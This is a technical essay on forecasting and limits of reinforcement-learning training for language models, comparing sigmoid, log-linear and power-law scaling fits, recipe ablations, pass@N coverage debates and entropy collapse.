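With C_mid at 10,909, going from 8 to 16 times C_mid would extend the run from about 87,000 to 175,000 GPU-hours. The team could probably detect the gain of 0.008, because each measurement uses many attempts. But the gain is less than half the margin of error between runs, so repeating the same recipe with a different random seed could easily change the result by more. At that point, the compute is probably better used to look for a different recipe.

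The calculation relies on C_mid, which is hard to estimate until the run is well past it. It also assumes that a flat curve stays flat, because a sigmoid can rise only once. That assumption would fail on the programming puzzles that Sun and colleagues used, where the success rate jumped after hundreds of steps near zero.

### Higher ceilings and faster recipes

Khatri and colleagues were more interested in comparing many recipes with little compute than in forecasting one. They fitted a curve to a fairly short run of each recipe, then compared the recipes' ceilings and learning speeds. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a commentary on the study, describes this as the most useful application of such fits. Scaling laws help a lab configure a pretraining run that it cannot try out first, whereas in RL they mostly help it decide which algorithm to keep running.

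The baseline resembled GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. GRPO works much like the sixteen-attempt example. Khatri and colleagues changed one part at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then trained the stable variants for longer. A few changes raised the ceiling by much more than the margin of error.

The loss is the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model's weights. In a large run, some GPUs write solutions while others update the model, so the model has changed slightly by the time it learns from each solution. To correct for this, the algorithm compares each word's probability under the current model with its probability under the version that wrote it. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, stops learning from a word once its probability has shifted past a set limit. CISPO, from the company MiniMax, keeps learning from every word but caps the weight it can have. Replacing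 DAPO's loss with CISPO's raised the ceiling by a large margin. The exact limit mattered a lot in DAPO, and the ceiling rose and then fell as the limit was relaxed. CISPO's cap could vary widely with little effect.

Another was numerical precision. The software that writes solutions and the software that trains the model do their arithmetic slightly differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same word even when the weights are identical. The loss depends on ratios of these probabilities, which makes training sensitive to small errors. Computing the last layer of the network with 32-bit numbers in both pieces of software raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Researchers disagree about what sets ceilings in general, but here much of the limit came from rounding, which was not apparent from the learning curve of the lower-precision recipe.

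Other changes mostly affected speed. In the usual setup, the model writes a batch of solutions and then trains on it, which leaves some GPUs idle. PipelineRL sends each weight update to the generating GPUs immediately, even in the middle of a solution. It reached a similar ceiling with much less compute. Different ways of averaging the loss and rescaling the rewards also made little difference to the ceiling.

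It isn't always clear whether a change affects the ceiling or the speed. Dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90 percent of the time raised the fitted ceiling in the early tests, but Khatri and colleagues list this kind of change under efficiency in their 2026 conference slides.

They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which reached a higher ceiling than the four published recipes they compared it with. They then varied its scale, which gave the fitted values below. Batch size is the number of solutions per update.

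| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL (batch of 768) | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch of 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Longer solutions (32,000 tokens) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

The standard limit was about 14,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per solution. Longer solutions and the largest batch each raised the ceiling by 0.035 but slowed progress, with C_mid more than four times as high. The larger model raised the ceiling most. It overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, not counting the extra compute needed to pretrain a larger model.

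### Why removing one part made little difference

Khatri and colleagues changed the parts of ScaleRL back to their baseline versions one at a time, training each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours, to check whether every part was still useful. The ceilings were all within the margin of error. Returning to lower precision, which had lowered the ceiling by 0.09 in the earlier test, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Returning to DAPO's loss mainly slowed the run, reducing B from 2.01 to 1.77.

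The most likely explanation is that the parts compensate for one another. DAPO-style losses are sensitive to small errors in the probabilities, so the baseline gained a lot from higher precision. CISPO seems to tolerate these errors better, so a recipe that already uses it has less to gain. But on Scout, removing the higher precision hurt performance again. Khatri and colleagues argue for keeping parts that look redundant in one setting because they may prevent instability in another.

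Some of the early differences may also have been less certain than they looked. The baseline became unstable near 3,500 GPU-hours. Dropping the first 1,500 and measuring every 100 updates leaves only about a dozen points for estimating its ceiling.

The gains from separate improvements therefore can't be added together. Better precision gave a rise of 0.09 and a new loss gave another large rise, but the combined recipe doesn't get both in full because the two changes partly solved the same problem. The value of a new method depends on the rest of the recipe, so even a careful trial on one recipe may poorly predict the method's effect on another.

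### Early leaders that fall behind

A recipe can learn faster than another and still have a lower ceiling. With the invented starting pass rate of 0.25, the fitted curves put the standard recipe at 0.53 after 5,000 GPU-hours and the large-batch recipe at 0.33. The large-batch recipe would catch up at about 42,000 GPU-hours and eventually lead by 0.035. A lab that chose the recipe with the higher pass rate at 5,000 GPU-hours would therefore choose the wrong one for a long run.

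Fitting a curve is meant to prevent this mistake by estimating the ceiling separately from the speed. But the slower recipe's ceiling is harder to estimate. At 5,000 GPU-hours, the large-batch run is less than halfway to its C_mid, so very different values of A could fit the data. A lab can choose reliably between the two recipes only if it runs the one that looks worse for quite a while.

### How many attempts per problem

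The same pattern appears when researchers vary the number of attempts the model makes at each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, a different group from the one behind *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours studying how best to divide up a budget of attempts. The total number of attempts in a run is

C = B_p · n · M

where B_p is the number of problems in each update, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. They varied n from 8 to 2,048. Their main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and two sets of problems, an easy set that it initially solved 30 to 60 percent of the time and a hard set that it solved at most about 6 percent of the time.

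With 32 problems per update, runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off. Runs with more attempts started more slowly but kept improving for longer, so the best number of attempts rose with the budget. On the easy set, it stopped rising at 512, and 2,048 attempts brought no further improvement. It stopped at a lower number on the hard set because many of the extra attempts went to problems that the model could not yet solve and gave it little to learn from. As with the networks of different sizes in Hex, each setting had its own plateau, while the best result across settings continued to rise.

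On easy problems, more attempts mainly made the model more consistent, measured by how often it got four out of four attempts right. On hard problems, they mainly increased the number of problems it solved at least once in four attempts.

For a single training problem, the theory in the *IsoCompute Playbook* favours more updates over more attempts. With many problems, more attempts work better, which the paper attributes to interference between problems, an effect Schaul and colleagues described in simpler tasks. In runs with 8 attempts per problem, the model's success rate on some easy problems fell from at least 30 percent to nearly zero. With 128 attempts and the same total compute, progress was more even across problems.

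Another possible explanation is that more attempts give a more accurate group average to compare each solution with. To test this, the researchers had the model make 256 attempts to compute the average but trained it on only 64 of them. This did about as well as using 64 attempts for both, while training on all 256 did better. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on a wider range of solutions.

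Khatri and colleagues found little effect from varying the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, with fitted ceilings between 0.585 and 0.610. But they covered a much narrower range and kept the batch size fixed, so more attempts per problem meant fewer problems per update. The two results are compatible. A plateau with 8 attempts per problem may still be a poor guide to how the same algorithm would perform with 128.

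The best number of attempts, n, changed with the model, the difficulty of the problems and the size of the training set, so it has to be found again for each new setting. With 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, for example, the best n was 256. Using 512 attempts led to overfitting, in which a model improves on its training problems but gets worse on new ones.

### Unstable runs and outside benchmarks

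All the accurate forecasts in the ScaleRL study come from runs that stayed stable. The baseline became unstable, and a recipe based on DeepSeek's did so after about 6,000 GPU-hours. In both cases, the warning sign was the share of solutions cut off by the length limit. In ScaleRL runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, that share stayed below 5 percent for more than 90 percent of training.

The ranking of recipes may also change between tasks. Bailey and colleagues chose CISPO as a baseline for theorem proving because of the ScaleRL results, and it did worst of the three RL methods they tried. The model's output lost its variety too early, a problem known as entropy collapse. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier ranking, because their model had already been through extensive RL training and they counted how many training problems it had ever solved, a measure that favours variety.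 Interconnects notes that the ScaleRL study also leaves open how the choice of training data affects the curves and which base model a lab should start from.

The forecasts predicted the pass rate on validation problems from the same source as the training data, and extra compute went into more passes through the same training set. The longest run also improved steadily on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition outside that source. But in some runs with smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the validation pass rate was still rising, so an accurate forecast of the validation curve would not have revealed the plateau.

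## Forecasts made before the plateau is visible: chess puzzles and Qwen3

The forecasts for the 100,000 GPU-hour run began after about nine-tenths of the improvement had happened. Most teams have to decide sooner, before scores level off. At that stage, the sigmoid and log-linear laws often fit about equally well. This is an identification problem, because the data do not contain enough information to determine the ceiling.

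### Two formulas for the same run

At Berkeley, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, on a mixture of maths and coding problems and fitted two formulas to its scores. One was the sigmoid law of Khatri and colleagues. The other was the log-linear law, a shape that Meta has also reported for its Muse Spark model:

R(C) = R₀ + b · ln(C / C_ref)

R₀ is again the starting score, C is the compute, and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses R₀. Each doubling of compute adds 0.69 × b to the score.

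On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the base model scored 14.3 percent. The best-fitting sigmoid had a ceiling of 46.6 percent, a midpoint at 830 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.56. The best-fitting straight line had b = 0.0952 and C_ref = 160 GPU-hours, so it rises by 6.6 points per doubling of GPU-hours. These parameters imply the following scores, in percent.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
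|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| 1,000 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| 2,000 | 40.1 | 38.3 |
| 4,000 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| 8,000 | 45.7 | 51.5 |
| 16,000 | 46.3 | 58.1 |
| 32,000 | 46.5 | 64.7 |

The first four rows cover roughly the range of the fit. The formulas differ there by less than 2 points, which is less than one problem on the 30-problem AIME 2024. They differ by about 6 points one doubling later and by 18 after three doublings.

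The current rate of improvement doesn't settle the matter, because different ceilings can produce the same rate. Under the sigmoid law, the gain per unit of ln C is

B × (share of the total gain already made) × (gain still to come)

Suppose a run has gained 10 points so far and is now gaining about 7 points per doubling. It could be halfway to a total gain of 20 points, with B = 2, or a quarter of the way to a total gain of 40, with B = 1.33. The rate is the same in both cases, but 10 points remain in the first and 30 in the second. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to measure how the rate is changing, which takes much more precise data than measuring the rate itself. A sigmoid is also closest to a straight line around its midpoint, so it can be hard to predict where a run will level off even with data from its period of fastest improvement.

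### Chess models from 5 million to 1 billion parameters

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* avoids the problem by not estimating ceilings for most of its runs. The study examines how the gains from RL depend on pretraining. This requires repeating both stages many times, which would be too expensive with ordinary language models, so the researchers used small models that write chess moves instead of words.

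The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. Next, they trained the models on examples that list several possible continuations of a game before choosing one. Finally, they used RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using four sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters.

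Only the 20-million-parameter models came close enough to a plateau for a sigmoid fit. Getting the larger models that far would have taken roughly ten times as much RL compute per run. The researchers therefore described each run by a log-linear law with two parameters: the score at a chosen reference level of compute, and the slope, which is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in compute. They treated this line as an approximation to the rising part of a sigmoid.

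Both parameters depended on pretraining. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at a reference level of 10¹⁶ FLOPs and −0.99 at 10²⁰. A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the models by loss exactly reverses their ranking by score. Pretraining loss predicted the score after a lot of RL better than it predicted the score just before RL began.

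The very tight correlation between pretraining loss and scores at 10²⁰ FLOPs is partly based on extrapolated scores, because the smallest models never used that much compute. By the study's own method of counting, 5,000 updates with solutions of the maximum length would take a 20-million-parameter model less than 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so its score at 10²⁰ is extrapolated.

The slope grew with the number of pretraining tokens. Ten times as many tokens raised the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute by about 1.7 percentage points. Model size had a smaller effect. This pattern held on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, but on the easiest ones the larger and better-trained models were already close to their limit, so their slopes were low. Low slopes on easy puzzles therefore don't show that more pretraining makes RL less effective.

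The 20-million-parameter models had the same architecture and RL recipe but differed in how much pretraining they had received. Their fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. The ceiling therefore depends on the starting model as well as the recipe, so a team that changes the starting model has to estimate it again.

### Forecasting a run before it starts

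Together, the two relationships give a forecast that needs no data from the RL run at all:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the score at the reference compute, and g gives the slope. To test the formula, the researchers left out one run at a time, refitted f and g to the other 35, and predicted the missing learning curve. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when they also had to predict the pretraining loss, and 1.0 when they used the measured loss.

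Larger models were harder to predict. When the researchers left out every run of one model size and predicted those runs from the rest, the typical error was between 1.3 and 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest, 680 million parameters. The error for the largest size is the most relevant to a laboratory, which normally wants to predict the performance of a model larger than any it has trained.

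The formula also predicts a model's general level much better than the shape of its learning curve. With predicted pretraining loss, the median R² within a single run was −0.86. A negative R² means that a flat line at the run's own average score would have been more accurate, although nobody could know that average before the run. The researchers point out that some runs were nearly flat, so an error of 2 or 3 points is large compared with the changes within the run. This is a fair defence of using the formula to choose between starting models, but it offers less reassurance to someone who wants to predict how much a particular model will gain from its next thousand updates.

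They also used the formula to compare ways of dividing a budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. The predicted score changes little near the best division, so the upward trend is more reliable than either percentage.

### The check on a maths model

Chess has exact rules and a vocabulary of 81 tokens, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it once, mainly on mathematical text, and saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same supervised training and RL on maths problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

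The agreement is encouraging, but this is a weaker test than the chess experiments. All 14 versions come from one pretraining run of one model, in which loss falls as the number of tokens rises, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more data. The chess experiments could, because they varied model size. The researchers call the Qwen3 experiment a qualitative case study.

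### Qwen3 from step 200 to step 350

Cheng and colleagues tested the sigmoid and the straight line on a more familiar kind of model, Qwen3-14B. They trained one copy on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to scores from the first 200 updates, then continued both runs to update 350, by which point each had used nearly twice as much compute as at update 200.

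The maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The maths-and-code run bent towards a plateau, and the straight line overestimated its later scores by a growing margin. On AIME 2024, that run had reached 46.2 percent by update 200, just under its fitted ceiling of 46.6, so its sigmoid predicted little further improvement on those problems.

How well each formula fitted the early scores would have been a poor guide to which one to trust. For the maths-only run, the sigmoid fitted the first 200 updates slightly better on four of five benchmarks, but the line gave the better forecast overall. For the maths-and-code run, the line fitted slightly better on ACPBench, a set of planning problems, but the sigmoid predicted the later scores there more accurately. The two formulas' R² values differed by at most 0.04 on every benchmark. The sigmoid also has one more free parameter than the line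 in these fits, so it can follow the data a little more closely even if that parameter doesn't improve the forecast.

Forecasts were most reliable for the maths benchmarks and for the average across all five. They were less reliable for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more during training. Those scores are harder to forecast partly because the maths-only run never trained on coding or planning problems, so a forecast also has to assume that the benefit of maths training will carry over at a steady rate. Khatri and colleagues did not need this assumption for their forecasts on held-out validation problems.

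Two runs of one model are too few to establish which formula is usually better, but they show that the better formula can change with the training data, even when the model and algorithm stay the same. The test also covers only about one doubling of compute, where choosing the wrong formula puts the forecast off by a few points. That error would grow quickly over the next few doublings.

### Why both laws fit

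Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why such different formulas describe the same training. They divide an answer into two parts, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. For a geometry problem, the model might choose coordinates or similar triangles, then do the calculation. The theory applies to a late period of training in which the model no longer gets better at carrying out strategies and improves only by choosing valid ones more often.

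Let p be the probability that the model chooses a valid strategy on a training problem. Apart from a small term that keeps the model near its starting point, p grows at a rate proportional to

[p(1 − p)]²

One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the algorithm learns little when nearly all attempts have the same result. The other appears because the network's outputs pass through a function that makes probabilities near 0 or 1 hard to change. Progress is therefore slow at first, faster in the middle, and slow again as p approaches 1. The rate is 0.0625 at p = 0.5, almost eight times the rate of 0.0081 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9.

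Training on one problem also affects other problems that the model treats as similar. If the odds of a valid strategy double on the training problem, the odds on a test problem are multiplied by some power of 2, and the exponent depends on how similar the two problems are. A benchmark score is an average over many such test problems.

Over a limited stretch of training, a sigmoid in log compute and a straight line both come close to the resulting curve, though neither matches it exactly. The theory's bound on the error shrinks with the square of the range of p in the fit, so halving that range cuts the bound to about a quarter. Neither formula is always better. In one worked case, where p rises from 0.65 to 0.95, the bound is 1.75 percentage points for the straight line and 4.9 for the sigmoid, even though improvement is already slowing down.

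The derivation makes the strong assumptions that there is only one training problem, that the valid strategies are equally likely at the start, and that learning to choose them always helps on the benchmark. Real training presumably involves other processes that could produce similar curves. But one example is enough to establish the theory's main point about ceilings, which is that the same process, over the same stretch, can closely match both a formula with a ceiling and one without. A good fit is therefore not evidence that a ceiling exists at the fitted level.

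In the theory, the fitted ceiling is a number that makes the sigmoid match the stretch under study, and it need not equal the score the run would eventually reach. Some of the Qwen3 fits show this clearly. For the maths-only run on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the fitted midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours, or about 20,000 updates, a hundred times the length of the fitted run. These numbers are almost no guide to what Qwen3 could learn about coding. The scores were rising slowly with no clear bend, and the fitting procedure could match that pattern with the beginning of a very large sigmoid.

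A fitted ceiling is more trustworthy when the run has continued well past the curve's midpoint and the estimate stays stable as later measurements are added. The longest run in the ScaleRL study met both conditions, but most runs end too early to do so.

### Model size, data and compute together

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried a third formula on a much wider range of models. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 maths problems. Their measure is the failure rate L, the share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong, and their law is a straight line when both the failure rate and compute are on logarithmic scales:

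log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

Here N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the starting level for each model size. This is a power law with its ceiling fixed at 100 percent, so each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. The exponent k measures how efficiently a model learns, and it rises with model size towards a limit:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

In one set of fits to the base models, K_max was 0.135 and N₀ was 13.1 billion parameters. This gives k = 0.047 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.114 for the 72-billion-parameter model, so doubling the compute removes about 3 percent of the smaller model's failures and 8 percent of the larger one's. Increasing model size improves efficiency only slightly above about 32 billion parameters. This limits how fast models learn but doesn't imply a limit on their scores.

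The law predicts that halving the failure rate would take the 72-billion-parameter model more than 400 times as much compute, and the 7-billion-parameter model about 2.5 million times as much. With any realistic amount of compute, the smaller model's curve would be hard to distinguish from a plateau.

Tan and colleagues used the law to predict the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model from models of up to 32 billion, and the later part of runs from the early part. They report R² values above 0.99, and similar fits for Llama 3 models. But these figures appear to cover all model sizes together, and average failure rates among the base models range from 0.94 for the smallest to 0.44 for the largest. Capturing that difference is enough to produce a high R², even if the formula misses some of the bend within each run. The chess study shows that accuracy across model sizes and accuracy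 within a run can differ greatly.

The amount of training data mattered mainly because it determined the number of updates. With the total number of training examples fixed, counting repeats, repeating a smaller set up to 25 times did no clear harm, but repeating it 100 times led to overfitting. Training improved scores on other maths benchmarks but hardly changed them on coding and science, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A forecast from this law therefore applies to maths, but probably not to much else.

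In an appendix, Tan and colleagues describe another formula that fits the same data. It is S-shaped, and each model's failure rate falls towards a floor that depends on the model's size, whereas the first formula implies that failures will keep shrinking towards zero. When they fitted the S-shaped formula to the first 30 percent of each run, it closely matched the rest. It also matched the 72-billion-parameter model, but only after they adjusted two of the formula's parameters to that model's own results. The runs were too short to show whether failures eventually level off.

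## What sets the ceiling in RL training of language models

Even when a run clearly levels off, its learning curve doesn't show what is holding the model back. The limit could come from the base model, the recipe or the supply of training tasks. A lab that blames the base model will spend its money on pretraining, one that blames the recipe will try other algorithms or settings, and one that blames the tasks will write more of them.

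### Higher Pass@1, lower Pass@N

The argument that the base model sets the ceiling rests mostly on comparisons of pass@1 with pass@N. In a hypothetical benchmark with two problems, a model solves problem A in 30 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent before RL. After RL, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B. If attempts are independent and the success rate on a problem is p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Averaging this chance over the two problems gives these scores, in percent.

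| Attempts (N) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| 8 | 54.6 | 50.0 |
| 32 | 73.8 | 50.0 |
| 128 | 96.2 | 50.0 |

RL has almost tripled the score for a single attempt, but with seven or more attempts the base model scores higher because it sometimes solves B. Researchers often call pass@N for large N the model's coverage.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions, most of which other groups had released, on maths, coding and visual problems. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems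 within 128 attempts. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell, so the usual learning curve would have shown only the improvement.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, and that the base model therefore limits what RL can achieve. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that the RL model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a distilled model, which learns from solutions written by a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

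Their figures also show that pass@1 can plateau well below this bound. They trained models with six RL algorithms, and on held-out problems each model's pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. Closing that gap completely would mean solving every solvable problem at the first attempt, which may be unrealistic, but a gap this large leaves plenty of room for a better recipe to improve pass@1.

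### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer to a maths problem by luck, and this is more likely to happen at least once in a thousand attempts than in one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. CoT stands for chain of thought, and K is the number of attempts.

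In the earlier example, four of sixteen attempts had correct answers. There are 1,820 ways to choose four of the sixteen, and 495 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@4 is 1 − 495/1,820, or 73 percent. If only two of the four correct answers rest on sound reasoning, 1,001 of the 1,820 choices contain neither of those two, so CoT-Pass@4 is 45 percent.

Wen and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with DAPO. A smaller reasoning model checked each solution several times. The base model caught up on pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the RL version stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the cutoff for the base model's training data. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon finds sound solutions.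 RL brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems that differ from DAPO's training data.

RL can improve reasoning even when the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer 90 percent of the time and unsound reasoning 30 percent of the time, and one solution in five uses sound reasoning. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.42. Sound solutions average 0.48 above that and unsound ones 0.12 below, so training favours sound reasoning. The effect disappears if unsound reasoning is just as likely to give the right answer.

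The learning signal from a problem also disappears once every attempt gets the right answer, even if the reasoning is flawed. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. A model can therefore have room to improve in ways the reward doesn't measure, even when its reward curve is at its maximum.

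This is a good reply to the maths results, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems each model could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the RL model's 25. On AIME 2024, leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had a sound solution for five of six problems and the RL model for four of six. These samples are very small. The base models also overtook the RL models on coding, and that result is harder to dismiss because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues examined only maths and mainly one pair of models, and they relied on another model to judge the reasoning.

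### Longer training and rare successes

Another reply is that most RL runs were too short and too narrow to show what RL can do. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments had often stayed within a single subject, such as maths, and had stopped before the model had enough time to explore. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and reported broader coverage on some tasks. But coverage shrank on others, so longer training doesn't remove the effect that Yue and colleagues described.

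In experiments on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, Cheng and colleagues found that training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection that the base model could rarely do, maths training raised both: Qwen3's pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1024 from 34.0 to 51.0 percent. If the base model had succeeded 3.8 percent of the time on every BoxNet problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. Its successes must have come mostly from a minority of the problems, so even a small improvement on the many others could raise pass@1024.

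The change in coverage also depended on the training data and the base model. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, Qwen3's coverage moved in opposite directions after training on maths alone and after training on maths and code. On AIME 2025, the same maths training moved coverage in opposite directions for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Pass@1 did not reliably show how coverage had changed. On BoxNet, for example, Gemma's pass@1 fell while its coverage rose.

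Cheng and colleagues explain these results with the theory they used for scaling laws, in which RL changes how often a model chooses each strategy. Pass@N depends mainly on problems with a success rate of around 1 in N. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 barely affects pass@1 but raises the chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts from about 10 percent to 87 percent. Making a rare but necessary strategy even rarer lowers that chance. Neither change requires the model to gain or lose a strategy, so broader coverage doesn't prove that RL taught the model anything new.

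They also looked directly for new strategies by collecting sixteen answers from each model on each of 240 questions and using a language model to help group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the RL model. Even so, 12.7 percent of the RL model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's answers to the same question used. On one programming problem, all sixteen base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while eleven of the RL answers used binary search, which is usually much faster.

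But sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy was new to the model. If the base model uses a strategy 2 percent of the time, sixteen attempts will not include it about 72 percent of the time. For forecasting, whether a strategy appears often enough for RL to reward it may matter more than whether the base model can produce it at all. A strategy that appears once in a million attempts is practically absent from a normal training run. This is one way the base model could limit a run without setting a fixed ceiling.

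### A ceiling calculated from entropy

The best-known argument for blaming the recipe concerns *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 99 percent and the other 1 percent, the entropy is 0.06. At zero entropy, all the model's attempts at a problem are identical, so RL has nothing to compare.

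Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families without any measures to preserve entropy. They averaged the entropy over all the tokens in the models' answers to training problems. This average fell steeply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, while scores rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73 percent of the loss of entropy and 76 percent of the improvement in score. After 800 updates, both figures were above 90 percent.

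A simple formula with two fitted constants, a and b, described the relation between the validation score R and the entropy:

R = −a · e^H + b

When entropy reaches zero, e^H equals 1, so the formula puts the ceiling at b − a. Suppose a model scores 33.6 percent when its entropy is 0.6 and 43.0 percent when its entropy is 0.3. These two points give a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, so the ceiling is 50 percent. A real forecast would use more points to average out the noise, but they could all come from early in the run. Cui and colleagues fitted the constants to the first 36 steps and predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1 percent, according to a blog summary that shares their paper's title, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025).

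That is much earlier than the sigmoid forecasts of the 100,000 GPU-hour run, but the entropy formula predicts only the score at a given level of entropy, not when the run will reach that level. Its ceiling also assumes that entropy will keep falling to zero, which depends on the recipe.

Cui and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to the way RL updates token probabilities. RL reinforces tokens that lead to better-than-average answers. This makes the model more certain and reduces entropy if the token was already likely, but increases entropy if it was unlikely. In their runs, the likely tokens tended to be the successful ones, so entropy fell overall.

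### What happened when entropy fell more slowly

A simple bonus for high entropy didn't solve the problem, so Cui and colleagues designed two methods that target the tokens responsible for most of the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of these tokens out of each update. KL-Cov lets them contribute but penalises large changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the code, gives average percentage scores over seven maths benchmarks.

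| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When entropy had flattened out in the GRPO run, it was still more than ten times as high with KL-Cov. The model's answers also kept getting longer. The larger model gained most on the hardest benchmarks, going from 21.8 to 36.8 percent on AIME 2024. The smaller model gained only 2 points on average. At least for the larger model, GRPO plateaued below the base model's limit. A ceiling calculated from the GRPO run could have been accurate for GRPO and still too low for KL-Cov.

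Later studies suggest that entropy is a less reliable guide than the formula implies. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) argues from a theoretical analysis that entropy and performance are not directly tied, and that an algorithm can keep entropy up while rewards improve by choosing carefully which attempts to learn from. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0 percent on MATH-500 at the end. The methods' final rankings did not follow their entropy.

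*SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that performance improves as entropy rises from very low levels, but only up to an optimal level. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) examines Clip-Higher, a common remedy for entropy collapse that lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further in each update. Clip-Higher prevented the collapse, but scores still stalled later. Falling entropy is therefore a useful warning, but stopping the fall doesn't guarantee further progress.

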